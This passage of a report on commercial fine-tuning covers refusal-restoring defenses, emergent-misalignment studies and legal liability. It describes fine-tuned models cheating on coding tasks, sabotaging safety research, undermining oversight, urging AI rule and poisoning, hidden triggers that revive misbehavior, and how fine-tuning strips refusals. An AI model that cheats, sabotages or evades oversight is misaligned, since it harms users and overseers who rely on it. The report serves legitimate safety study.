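| Mixing in safety examples tied to a secret marker | During | 6.9% | 91.5 | 43.2 | 13 minutes |
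| Limiting changes to the first tokens of an answer | During | 3.3% | 98.5 | 45.3 | 15 minutes |
| Adjusting training token by token with a safety signal | During | 0.0% | 99.0 | 45.7 | 147 minutes |
| Removing weights linked to harm | After | 10.8% | 92.5 | 44.1 | 2 minutes |
| Resetting some weights to their earlier values | After | 2.1% | 96.8 | 44.9 | 80 minutes |
| Training on one chosen refusal | After | 0.0% | 99.4 | 45.8 | 1 minute |

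The last method is Zhang and colleagues' own, and a paper's own method usually does well in its comparisons, but the margin is large. They chose the example from 256 candidates, looking for one that restored refusals without affecting performance on the task, and trained on it for ten passes. The example was an ordinary question about bypassing security checks, paired with a two-sentence refusal.

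The repair also worked after much more harmful training. When the researchers mixed 100 harmful examples into the database queries, Llama 3.1 8B answered 96.7% of harmful requests. The repair reduced that to zero, while the task score fell only from 97.3 to 97.1. Mistral 7B's rate fell from 98.2% to 17.0%, which is still high but below the 23.6% it had before fine-tuning.

On GPT-4.1, mixing in marked safety examples left 3.9% of answers harmful and lowered the MMLU score from 86.4 to 84.3. Repairing the model with ten refusals gave better results on both measures.

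Customers can run this repair themselves, without waiting for providers to adopt it, as a second small job on the fine-tuned model. Training on ten short examples costs a few cents. OpenAI customers can do this until 6 January 2027, and Microsoft also allows further training of fine-tuned OpenAI models. Customers should then repeat their own tests, because a repaired model might refuse too much. They also have to repeat the repair after any later training.

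No single method is likely to be enough. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, tested defenses applied before, during and after training under the same conditions. A defense designed for one stage rarely stopped an attack made at another, and how well it worked depended on the model and on how much safety training the model had received. A provider would have to retest its defenses for each new model it opens to tuning.

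Automatic repair would also frustrate some legitimate customers. A security firm may pay for fine-tuning so that the model stops refusing its staff's questions about malware, and a repair could restore those refusals. The provider could exempt such firms after checking who they are and how they will use the model, but it would then be approving customers individually again.

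## Alignment research done through fine-tuning services

Some academics and nonprofit staff who study alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their developers and users intend, used these services to deliberately train models to misbehave. They could not download GPT-4o, and few could have afforded the machines to train a model of its size. Through OpenAI's service, they could train two copies of it on files that differed in one respect, ask both the same questions, and trace any difference in the answers to the files. The training was also fairly cheap, averaging $120 a job in Egler and colleagues' audit study.

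Several effects that researchers found through fine-tuning services are strong in GPT-4o but weak or missing in the small open-weight models that a university could train on its own hardware.

### GPT-4o and the insecure code

The best-known result came from Truthful AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that Owain Evans started in 2022. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), his group first wanted to know whether a model can describe behavior it picked up in training. The group trained GPT-4o on examples of people who preferred a 50% chance of $100 to a certain $50. The examples contained no words like "risk", but when the researchers asked the model how it makes decisions, it answered "bold" and "risk-seeking".

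Jan Betley and others in the group then tried the same thing with insecure code. They paired each of 6,000 requests, such as one for a function that copies a file, with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. The model trained on these examples rated the security of its own code at 15 out of 100. It also rated its own alignment at 40 out of 100, which led the researchers to investigate further.

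In February 2025, Betley and colleagues published a result they called "emergent misalignment". In response to ordinary questions, their fine-tuned model wrote that AIs should rule the world, praised the Nazis, and suggested that a user who had had enough of their husband bake him muffins laced with antifreeze. The training file had nothing to do with any of these topics. The same model refused a request for a napalm recipe.

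The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set of 48. GPT-4o without the extra training almost never did. The 5.9% figure is the fairer estimate because, as *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out, Betley and colleagues fixed the 48 questions in advance but chose the eight afterward, to show interesting behavior.

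The group then changed the training file to find out which part of it caused the misalignment. Evans describes these controls in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, an interview from the summer of 2026. When the researchers trained on secure code instead, the misalignment disappeared. When they kept the flaws but had the user ask for them, for example to show a computer security class, it mostly disappeared. So the flawed code alone wasn't enough, and the assistant in the examples also had to slip it to someone who hadn't asked for it.

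Emergent misalignment differs from the loss of refusals. The group also compared the model trained on insecure code with models trained to stop refusing harmful requests. On innocent questions such as "What's your wish?", the insecure-code model gave malicious answers much more often. A test made up of harmful requests could miss the problem, since the model that recommended antifreeze had refused to help with napalm.

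In a small survey, the group asked researchers to predict the outcome without revealing it, and the respondents did not expect it.

### Other data and other models

Insecure code turned out to be a fairly weak trigger of misalignment. A group at Imperial College London trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports, and got malicious answers 40% of the time. Others have since found similar rates. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data, which raised the model's rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) collected 1,344 answers from each of three models and classified 26.8% as misaligned for the model trained on medical data, 34.5% for the one trained on financial data and 27.3% for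 the one trained on sports data. The studies used different questions and judges, so their figures can't be used to rank the models.

The effect of fine-tuning on insecure code depends heavily on the starting model. Betley and colleagues found lower rates of misalignment in GPT-3.5 Turbo than in GPT-4o, and none in GPT-4o mini unless they asked it for code. Evans suspects that smaller models don't understand why writing insecure code is bad. To understand this, a model has to notice the flaw and recognize that the user didn't ask for it and may run the code without knowing about it.

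Schreiber and Goldstein tested this more thoroughly. They trained GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models, of up to 671 billion weights, on insecure code, and trained a second copy of each on secure code. Each copy then completed a set of 240 neutral sentences three times. One sentence was about what the writer would do to someone who had betrayed them. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the endings from 0 to 10. The researchers counted only the difference between the two copies' scores, which removes the general loss of safety that any fine-tuning can cause.

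GPT-4o's gap was 2.38 points. Among the open-weight models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed a significant gap in both of two training runs, averaging 3.74 and about 1.1 points respectively. Three others showed one in only one run. All the models with a consistent gap had more than 200 billion weights, if an outside estimate of GPT-4o's size is right.

The same researchers then trained the 12 open-weight models on reckless medical advice, and all 12 became misaligned on the same test, so the effect may be less rare than the earlier result suggests. Part of this may be the trained behavior itself, because a test about harm and human safety overlaps with advice that endangers patients. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tries to separate the trained behavior from broader misalignment. It measures how much each model changed from its starting model on eight kinds of misbehavior,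 pairs every harmful training file with a harmless one, and reports refusals and lost ability separately.

### OpenAI's follow-up

In June 2025, OpenAI researchers published a study of the effect, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and math, and then write correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to them. Training GPT-4o on wrong answers from any of the fields caused broad misalignment, while training it on the correct answers did not. For example, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. The subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than the obviously wrong ones.

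*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* also reports training o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning. One grader rewarded accurate answers and another rewarded inaccurate ones. Misalignment grew as training with the second grader continued. A grader returns only a number, which carries far less information than a written answer, so the paper concludes that broad misalignment must be easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it. In its reasoning before answering, o3-mini sometimes adopted another character, such as a "bad boy persona".

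OpenAI could then examine GPT-4o's internal activity, which no customer could do. Its researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared each feature's activity before and after the harmful training, using the 44 questions from their misalignment test. They then raised and lowered the activity of the 1,000 features that looked most relevant, out of 2.1 million, one at a time. Ten had a strong effect on misalignment. The feature with the strongest effect responded to text in which morally dubious characters speak, such as war criminals and fictional villains. Raising it made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and lowering it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

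Most of these files were artificial, and companies don't usually train on 6,000 wrong answers deliberately. OpenAI's results with data written by people are mildly reassuring for ordinary customers. Broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

The evidence from developers' own training is more worrying. Anthropic trained a Claude model to code using its usual methods, but included some tasks on which the model could cheat. As the model learned to cheat, it developed unrelated bad behavior, and when Anthropic used it on a real codebase for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, notes that models might discover this kind of cheating by themselves, which is not true of insecure code written for an experiment. OpenAI found a milder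 effect, in which cheating on real coding tasks made its model more deceptive and more likely to undermine oversight but did not make it broadly malicious.

### Disputed causes

Evans's favored explanation starts from pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate every kind of writer on the internet. Later training teaches it to play one more character, the helpful assistant. If that character starts secretly adding flaws to people's code, training favors a personality that fits this behavior. Generally malicious people are common in the pretraining text, while people who are malicious only when writing Python hardly ever appear, so the model is more likely to become malicious in general.

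If that is right, the file should not need to contain any bad behavior, as long as its examples point to a particular character. Truthful AI tested this with 90 harmless answers about things like favorite music, each true of Adolf Hitler and of many other people. After training on them, the model said its name was Adolf Hitler and expressed his political views, which were not in the file. About 70 facts were enough, and a filter that reads one record at a time would have passed them all. In another version, the facts made up 3% of an otherwise normal file and had their own formatting, and the model took on the persona only when a question used that formatting. The group also found, by accident, that training on 200 answers giving outdated 19th-century names for birds could make some models, but not others, write as if they were living in that century and name the electric telegraph as a recent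 invention.

Schreiber and Goldstein instead attribute the misalignment to training for too long, because in their runs the model usually learned to write insecure code before it became misaligned. They also found that models that were better aligned at the start lost more of that alignment, which suggests to them that training wears away something the model already has. This doesn't fit well with OpenAI's finding that a version of GPT-4o without safety training, which had much less alignment to lose, became about as misaligned as the normal version after training on wrong answers.

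The evidence on timing is also mixed. On insecure code, Schreiber and Goldstein could stop training before misalignment appeared and keep an average of 93% of what the model had learned. On medical advice, misalignment appeared after an average of 38.6% of the progress on the task, and no stopping point avoided it while keeping 90% of what the model had learned. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several learning schedules on one narrow task and found no strong case in which a model learned the task equally well and came out better aligned. However, they could use a model's internal activity before the harmful training to partly predict which questions it would later answer badly. This suggests, as the character account does, that something in the starting model matters. In November 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* still described the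 cause as contested.

### Remedies that leave something behind

One remedy is to ask for the bad behavior during training. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inoculation Prompting*, mainly on GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service. In their simplest test, they trained the model on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and removed it after training, the model mostly answered in English but still often used capitals.

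Schreiber and Goldstein added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three training files that cause emergent misalignment. They report that misalignment fell sharply in all three cases and that the models still learned the narrow task. In GPT-4.1 mini, the misalignment rate fell from about 20% to about 3%. The method resembles the system-prompt defense that Kaczér and colleagues tested, but a customer can apply it without the provider's help.

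Tan and colleagues base their explanation on the training loss. Training changes a model most where the example answer is improbable. Once the instruction makes bad answers probable, the model has less to learn from them, and training does less to change how it behaves without the instruction. This explanation also accounts for Betley and colleagues' classroom control, where the user's request made the bad answers probable. A similar prompt that described the assistant as writing code, without mentioning the flaws, did not work.

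Correcting a misaligned model with more fine-tuning looks easy. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that a model misaligned by training on insecure code returned to 0% misalignment after fine-tuning on 120 examples of secure code.

But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that three common remedies can hide the problem: diluting the bad data with good data, training on good data afterward, and inoculation prompting. With each remedy, models passed ordinary tests, but the misbehavior could return when a prompt resembled the original training data. Evans gives an example in which most of the training file consisted of normal recipes, and only the fish and seafood recipes contained something poisonous. The resulting model gave sensible advice about making money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo from ships when asked about making money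 in the maritime industry.

Tan and colleagues had seen something similar when some system prompts, including "You write secure code", brought the misalignment back in their treated models.

This weakens the general case for small repairs. The ten refusals repaired GPT-4.1's answers to plain requests, but the researchers would have needed to test it in many other contexts, especially ones involving databases, to show that the problem was gone. Customers who repair a model should also test it with prompts that resemble their training file.

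Schreiber and Goldstein propose a remedy applied during fine-tuning, which is to lower the learning rate. Training GPT-4o at 0.03 times the default rate kept 97.7% of its performance on the task and cut the gap in alignment from 2.38 points to 0.56. The lower rate costs the customer nothing extra if the number of tokens stays the same. However, they tried only one reduced rate, and on only one closed model.

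### Traits that pass through numbers

Evans and others at Truthful AI also helped study subliminal learning, which is directly relevant to distillation. In the basic experiment, researchers tell a "teacher" model to love owls and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers in the right format, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student never sees the instruction about owls, but after fine-tuning it names owls as its favorite animal about 60% of the time.

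The transfer works best when teacher and student descend from the same model. Numbers from a GPT model did not pass the preference to a Llama model, so the lists probably don't contain a hidden meaning that any reader could find. Evans guesses that changing a model's preferences also slightly changes the numbers it produces, and that training another copy to match those numbers pushes the copy's preferences the same way.

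Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied subliminal learning in small open-weight models, using 10,000 number lists per experiment. They varied the adapter's rank and the system prompt. In one set of experiments, they measured the share of Qwen2.5-7B's answers that mentioned wolves after it was trained on lists written by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The share before training was 8.9%.

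| System prompt in training | System prompt in the test | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | Qwen's default | 20.8% | 50.4% | 22.0% |
| Qwen's default | None | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.7% |
| ChatGPT's | ChatGPT's | 97.9% | 95.7% | 17.9% |
| ChatGPT's | Qwen's default | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

Subliminal learning was weak at very low and very high adapter ranks, and vanished when the researchers trained all the weights. It also nearly vanished when the system prompt in testing differed from the one in training. The best rank depended on the animal, and for dolphins the effect did not appear at any rank. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is fragile and comes from the adapter method. But Evans's group also produced it in tiny networks that recognize handwriting, so adapters are probably not the whole explanation.

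When a company trains GPT-4.1 mini on GPT-4.1's answers, the small model can pick up only traits that the larger one has, and the ticket company's larger model has no hidden preference or hostility. The company can't check, though, whether the two models were developed from the same earlier model. Evans mentions that a habit of refusing to believe the year was 2026 passed from one of Google's Gemini models to another even though researchers had filtered out examples of it. The two models were trained separately, so he suspects the cause was subtle hints in the text and not the same mechanism. Either way, a company that filters the larger model's answers should also test the small model for the faults it was trying to filter out.

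### What the service hides from researchers

Nief and colleagues worked on open-weight models because OpenAI hasn't disclosed its training method, and their results show why the method matters. Subliminal learning appears reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's service, but in Qwen only at certain adapter ranks. These findings may be the same one if OpenAI trains adapters, but they contradict each other if it updates all the weights. When a researcher asked, OpenAI did say that it doesn't add examples or hidden instructions to customers' files.

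Even the progress reports need decoding. *OpenAI finetuning metrics*, a post by researchers who used the service, found that OpenAI computes token accuracy over two extra tokens besides the answer. For a model that guesses between "True" and "False", the reported accuracy is therefore not 50% but

(0.5 + 1 + 1) ÷ 3 = 0.83

If each label is a single token, the company that sorts tickets into three groups would see 78% even if the model guessed at random.

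OpenAI can also affect how a fine-tuned model behaves without changing its weights. *OpenAI Responses API changes models behavior* describes a model that researchers trained to write ungrammatically. It made grammatical errors in almost 90% of its answers through the older of OpenAI's two interfaces, but in 10% through the newer one, which had become the default on OpenAI's test page. The researchers at first thought the training had failed. They suspect that the two interfaces format the conversation differently, so the newer one no longer supplies the cue the model had learned. Most of their other models differed less between the interfaces, and the strength of emergent misalignment showed no clear change, but answers to some individual questions did differ. A model could therefore pass a safety test through one interface and fail it through the other.

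OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* reference includes commands for managing checkpoints, so Schreiber and Goldstein overstate when they write that the service gives no access to them. But the service saves checkpoints at the end of each epoch, which would have been too late for their runs, because each run lasted a single epoch and the safe stopping points fell inside it. A researcher willing to wait could get earlier checkpoints by splitting the training file into eight parts and running eight jobs in a row, each starting from the result of the last.

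Together these gaps make a failed replication hard to interpret. The original finding may have been a fluke, OpenAI may have changed a default, or the second team may have used a different interface. Results can also vary by chance between runs. Schreiber and Goldstein got a difference of 3.06 points on one run of DeepSeek-V3.1 and 4.42 on the next.

Data review has caused less trouble for alignment research than one might expect. OpenAI accepted the insecure code and the files behind Egler and colleagues' harmful models. The known obstructions, such as those that Jesson and Fraser and colleagues met, are smaller. Still, published results probably lean toward data that looks harmless, because wrong car advice passes review more easily than openly violent text. The review is also part of the experiment, because researchers can't know which records the filter would have stopped in another year.

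### After OpenAI's closure

Several of these results are already out of reach. As of 5 December 2026, outsiders can rerun them to the following extent:

| Experiment | Model | Can an outsider repeat the training? |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, Betley and colleagues | GPT-4o | Apparently no longer at OpenAI; on Azure only existing customers, if Microsoft still accepts jobs |
| Inoculation prompting, Tan and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Until 6 January 2027 at OpenAI, for customers who still have access; longer on Azure |
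| Subliminal learning, Truthful AI | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models | Only the GPT-4.1 part, as above |
| Flawed graders, OpenAI | o3-mini | No; OpenAI used an internal version of its service |
| Cheating on coding tasks, Anthropic | A Claude model | No; Anthropic used its own training setup |
| Schreiber and Goldstein's comparison | 12 open-weight models | Yes, for as long as someone keeps copies of the weights |

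When OpenAI shuts down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in January, the models fine-tuned from them will also become unavailable, and nobody will be able to ask the model that recommended antifreeze any new questions. Research groups that still have such models should run today's larger question sets on them before then and publish the answers. Azure is only a partial substitute, because Microsoft hosts the same GPT-4.1 models but sets its own defaults and safety tests. It would help if teams that can still use both services fine-tuned with the same file on each and compared the results.

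Public reaction to the closure has come mostly from developers with products to maintain. But one of them also regretted the loss for experimenters in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, and wrote that the remaining models offered "nothing emergent, novel, inspirational, educational".

Researchers can also work with a developer instead of using a public service. Truthful AI worked with Anthropic on ways to find and adjust traits such as sycophancy inside a model, and Egler's audit study came out of an Anthropic fellowship. These arrangements can give researchers deeper access to a model than a fine-tuning service does, but the developer decides who takes part and has a say in what they study. The discovery of emergent misalignment is a good argument for keeping some access that doesn't require permission, because outsiders found it by accident in OpenAI's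 flagship model before OpenAI investigated it.

Researchers can now do much of the same work with open-weight models. Training on insecure code has a stronger effect on DeepSeek-V3.1 than on GPT-4o, and researchers can save DeepSeek-V3.1 at any step, choose the rank and the loss, and read its internal activity. Tinker, from Thinking Machines Lab, offers models of up to a trillion weights and gives research grants. Some of its published training recipes began as grantees' projects. But Tinker trains only adapters, so researchers can't use it for full fine-tuning, which made subliminal learning disappear in Nief and colleagues' tests.

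For studying how training generalizes, that is an adequate substitute, and in most respects a better one. OpenAI's self-serve customers could never train models newer than those from spring 2025, so researchers lose less access to the frontier than it might seem. But the closure does end outside tests of how OpenAI's own models respond to fine-tuning. Chua, who works on many of these studies, describes one in which GPT-4.1, after training to claim that it is conscious, acquired preferences that were not in the training data. Testing another developer's model can show whether the same thing happens there, but not whether the GPT-4.1 result was sound.

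Researchers who need a closed model can still tune Gemini 3.8 Flash through Google, and companies will build products on tuned versions of it. The insecure-code experiment, with its secure-code and classroom controls, would be a sensible first experiment to run on it.

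## Who is responsible for a customer's fine-tuned model

Under the providers' standard contracts, the customer carries most of the responsibility for what its fine-tuned model does. But someone harmed by the model hasn't signed those contracts, and EU and US law may let that person sue the provider as well.

### What the customer agrees to

OpenAI holds the customer responsible for everything that happens under its account, including what the public does through the customer's product. The customer must ensure that all this activity complies with the law and OpenAI's policies. The customer is also "solely responsible" for judging whether the model's answers are accurate and suitable for its purpose, so it still has to run its own tests on a model that passed OpenAI's. Under the June 2026 copy of Microsoft's Product Terms, the customer is likewise solely responsible for any application or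 agent it builds.

OpenAI may suspend a customer that breaks the agreement or its policies, without warning if the matter is urgent. Microsoft promises to suspend no more than is reasonably necessary and to give notice unless it thinks it must act at once. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' contracts, reports in a machine-written summary that Google can suspend a customer that doesn't fix a policy violation within 24 hours. A suspension does more harm if the customer's product depends on a fine-tuned model, because no other company can run that model.

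Customers can't recover much if the model performs badly. OpenAI caps each side's total liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and ConductAtlas reports the same cap in the agreement dated 1 January 2026. A company sending 1,000 support replies a day through a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini would pay about $380 a year. If it lost a client because of bad replies, it could recover no more than that unless it proved gross negligence or willful misconduct. It would also have to bring its claim in private arbitration.

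The cap doesn't cover indemnities, which are promises to pay the other side's costs when an outsider sues. Customers promise to cover OpenAI for claims about their applications and content, including the model's output. A company could therefore owe OpenAI a large legal bill over a model that cost $5.25 to train. An older version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* covered only the application, the inputs and breaches of the agreement. Where a failure could kill or seriously injure someone, Microsoft requires the customer to cover Microsoft's costs without limit, even for claims that Microsoft designed the service negligently.

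Large buyers can get better terms. In the version of its agreement approved for US government buyers on 30 April 2026, OpenAI dropped the customer's duty to indemnify it and its own right to suspend for policy violations. It also lifted the liability cap for injury or death caused by its negligence.

SAMexpert's *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026) reports that since August, Microsoft's standard terms give no warranty on anything its consultants deliver, including machine-learning models, even when the client has paid for it. Microsoft still promises to do the work professionally, and a separate services agreement can set different terms.

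### Copyright claims

Providers accept more responsibility for copyright claims. All four promise to defend customers against claims that a model's output infringes someone's intellectual property, but their conditions for fine-tuned models differ.

| Provider (date of terms) | Does the promise cover a fine-tuned model? | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (November 2026) | Apparently yes, if the customer had the right to use its training files | Safety features left on; no reason to expect infringement; output not altered or combined with other companies' products; not a beta service |
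| Microsoft (June 2026) | Yes, if the customer had sufficient rights to the training data | Filters left on; Microsoft's published safeguards in place |
| AWS (May 2026) | Only if the infringement would have happened without the fine-tuning | Filters left on; enough records kept to show that the customer qualifies |
| Google Cloud (2026) (April 2026) | Not stated | Generally available Gemini models |

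Customers who fine-tune a model to save money on shorter prompts could lose Microsoft's copyright protection if they also cut the system prompt it requires. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* says this prompt must tell the model to avoid copyright infringement. The customer must also test whether its product reproduces other people's work, and keep the test report in case of a claim. Writing tools need a filter that blocks protected text. According to SAMexpert, these rules apply even to customers who never change the default settings.

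In May, Amazon's list of covered services included Nova Micro, Lite and Pro and models built with Nova Forge, but not Nova 2 Lite. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) reports three additions to the list on 20 August, none of them a model customers can tune. A company about to tune Nova 2 Lite should ask Amazon whether the promise covers it.

Google promises to cover infringement claims over both its training data and its models' output. *Shared fate* (Suggs and Venables, 2023) limited the second promise to customers who don't try to infringe and who use tools such as source citation. Google's list of covered services doesn't mention tuned models, so a customer should ask Google to confirm in writing whether they are covered.

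These differences matter most when fine-tuning on a clean training file leads a model to recite copyrighted books, which researchers found in 2026 can happen. Amazon's customer would probably have to pay, since the fine-tuning caused the model to recite the passages. OpenAI's and Microsoft's customers would have a good case for protection if they had met the conditions. But a customer that had read the research might have had reason to expect the infringement, and OpenAI could refuse to pay on that ground.

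None of the four promises covers a claim over a stranger's leaked email address, because that claim concerns privacy rather than intellectual property. An OpenAI customer might even have to pay OpenAI's costs, since the address appeared in the model's output.

### When EU law treats the customer as the model's developer

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning the company that develops the model and puts it on the market, regardless of who hosts it. Since 2 August 2025, providers have had to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

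Under the EU AI Act, a customer that modifies a model can become the legal provider of the modified model. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 set the threshold at a modification that uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. Customers of closed models usually don't know that figure, so the guidelines give fixed thresholds to use instead. These are a third of 10²⁵ operations for models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

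Suppose a customer trains on 10 million tokens for three passes, and the model has 200 billion weights. Providers don't publish the sizes of their closed models, so the last number is an assumption. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, two to run the text through the model and four to work out the updates:

6 × 200 billion × 30 million = 3.6 × 10¹⁹ operations

The higher threshold, a third of 10²⁵, is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. This job falls short of it by a factor of about 93,000, and of the lower threshold by a factor of more than 900. To reach the higher threshold, the customer would need to train on 2.8 trillion tokens, which would cost $69 million at OpenAI's price for GPT-4.1. One pass over the 10 billion tokens used for Harvey's custom legal model, assuming the same model size, would also fall short, by a factor of about 280.

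The rule might apply to only a few companies, and a customer that did cross the threshold would have to document just its own changes, such as the new training data.

However, computation is a poor measure of how fine-tuning affects safety. The ten-example job that removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals used a negligible amount. The threshold makes sense for paperwork, because nobody would gain from thousands of small companies documenting models they can't inspect. The original developer of a systemic-risk model must assess and reduce large-scale dangers, arguably including those created by the fine-tuning it sells. But the model-level rules give nobody a clear duty to prevent smaller-scale harms, such as a homework app giving one child dangerous advice.

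### High-risk uses in the EU

The Act also regulates finished products, which it calls AI systems, according to their use, and these rules matter much more to customers. For example, a company that fine-tunes a closed model into a tutor and sells it to schools is the legal provider of the tutor from the start, because it puts the system on the market under its own name.

Whether the heavier duties apply depends on what the tutor does. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes judging students' learning in schools, even if the result is only used to decide what they study next. The list probably doesn't cover a bot that explains fractions on request, but it probably does cover one that marks the answers and picks the next lesson. The maker of a covered bot needs risk management, records, human oversight and a formal assessment before sale.

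A company can also take on these duties by changing someone else's system. It becomes the legal provider if it gives a general assistant a high-risk purpose or substantially modifies a system that was already high-risk. For example, a company that trained a general office chatbot to rank job applicants would become the provider, no matter how little computation the training used.

The original legal provider must then give the company the information it needs, unless the provider had clearly ruled out high-risk use. This could be a problem for customers of closed models, since providers have been reluctant to disclose even their training method. Before training, a company planning a high-risk product should agree with the provider on what information it will receive.

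The 2026 amendments to the law delayed the duties for listed uses, such as education and hiring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

### The new EU product liability rules

The revised Product Liability Directive may affect customers sooner. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly counts software as a product, including AI and software supplied over the internet. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, but not a business's lost profits.

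Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market counts as its manufacturer. This fits a company that downloads an open-weight model and trains it itself, but it fits a hosted service less well, because the directive treats changes that a manufacturer authorizes as within its control. OpenAI and Google authorize every fine-tuning job they accept, and run it themselves. A court could therefore treat the fine-tuned model as still within the provider's control, though no court has yet had the chance to decide this.

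The maker of the tutor would be liable in any case, as manufacturer of the finished product. The provider might also be liable, as maker of a defective component. If both are liable, the injured student can claim full compensation from either. The provider could avoid liability by showing that the defect came from the tutor's design, and the two companies would probably spend most of the case arguing about this.

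Neither company can use a contract to limit what it owes the student, but they can use one to shift the cost between themselves. If a student won damages from OpenAI, OpenAI could seek repayment from the tutor's maker under the indemnity, and the usual cap wouldn't apply. The directive lets students choose which company to sue, which mainly protects them when the smaller company has no money.

### United States

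The US has no general federal statute on liability for AI, so an injured person would mostly rely on state negligence and product liability law. In a negligence case, the court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care. Research showing that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals has been public since 2023, so a customer that ran no safety tests would have trouble arguing that this was unforeseeable. A provider that knows the same research and tests for only a few kinds of harm would have a similar problem.

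The most relevant ruling is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit by a mother whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead. The judge treated the chatbot app as a product, at least for claims about its design rather than the ideas in its conversations. She also let the mother pursue Google as a component maker, because the complaint alleged that Google had helped put its own technology into the app.

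That reasoning could apply to a company that supplies and trains the model behind someone else's product. But the court was ruling early in the case, on whether the claims could proceed, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial. No US court appears to have decided who is legally responsible for a customer's fine-tuned model. Arbitration clauses will keep many disputes between customers and providers out of public courts, so the first ruling will more likely come in a lawsuit brought by an injured user.

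Since 1 January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule covers customers who fine-tune a model, because fine-tuning modifies it. They can still argue that they took reasonable care, or that somebody else caused the harm.

State laws on frontier models, the most powerful ones, barely affect these customers. California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the developer's own fine-tuning counts toward that total. The 10-million-token job above is about 2.8 million times too small to qualify. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets the same threshold.

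An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by making the original developer consider the dangers of modified versions of its model. It would have passed responsibility to anyone who fine-tuned the model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

### Two positions, tested on a tutoring bot

Suppose a ten-person company sells a homework helper for 13-year-olds. It fine-tunes GPT-4.1 mini on Azure with 3,000 conversations by good human tutors, none of them harmful. The model passes Microsoft's safety test, and the company checks that its maths is right and its tone is kind. Nobody notices that it now refuses less often. A student asks how to make a smoke bomb, which the original model would have declined to explain. The fine-tuned model gives patient, encouraging instructions, and the student is badly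 burned.

One position is that Microsoft should be responsible for a customer's fine-tuned model, because only the provider can see the weights and compare the model before and after training. Microsoft also sees thousands of fine-tuning jobs, so it could learn long before any one customer that a certain kind of data weakens refusals. Repairing the model may take only a second, small training job on a few refusals. In this case, Microsoft's test was also too narrow, because a chemistry question could fall outside all four of its categories.

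The objection to holding the provider liable is that it knows little about the customer's product. Microsoft may not know that the users are children. Amazon promises not to look at customized models except to run its service or obey the law. A provider liable for every customer's product would have to break such promises, raise its prices, or sell only to customers it had vetted. It could also stop offering fine-tuning, as OpenAI's withdrawal shows.

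The opposite position is that the company is responsible, because it chose the data and sold the result to children. Only the company could have tested the model with its own system prompt and the sort of questions 13-year-olds ask, and the test would have cost little.

But the company could have read all 3,000 conversations without finding anything wrong. It had bought a model that its maker had trained to refuse harmful requests, and the fine-tuned version had passed Microsoft's check, so the company had some reason to think it would still refuse them. The company also has ten employees and probably can't pay damages for a serious injury.

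Each company should be responsible for the checks that only it can easily make. Microsoft should run the same harmful requests through the starting model and the fine-tuned one, and give the customer both scores for each category. A pass alone wouldn't show how fine-tuning changed the model's responses, which the customer needs to know. The customer should then test the finished tutor with children in mind.

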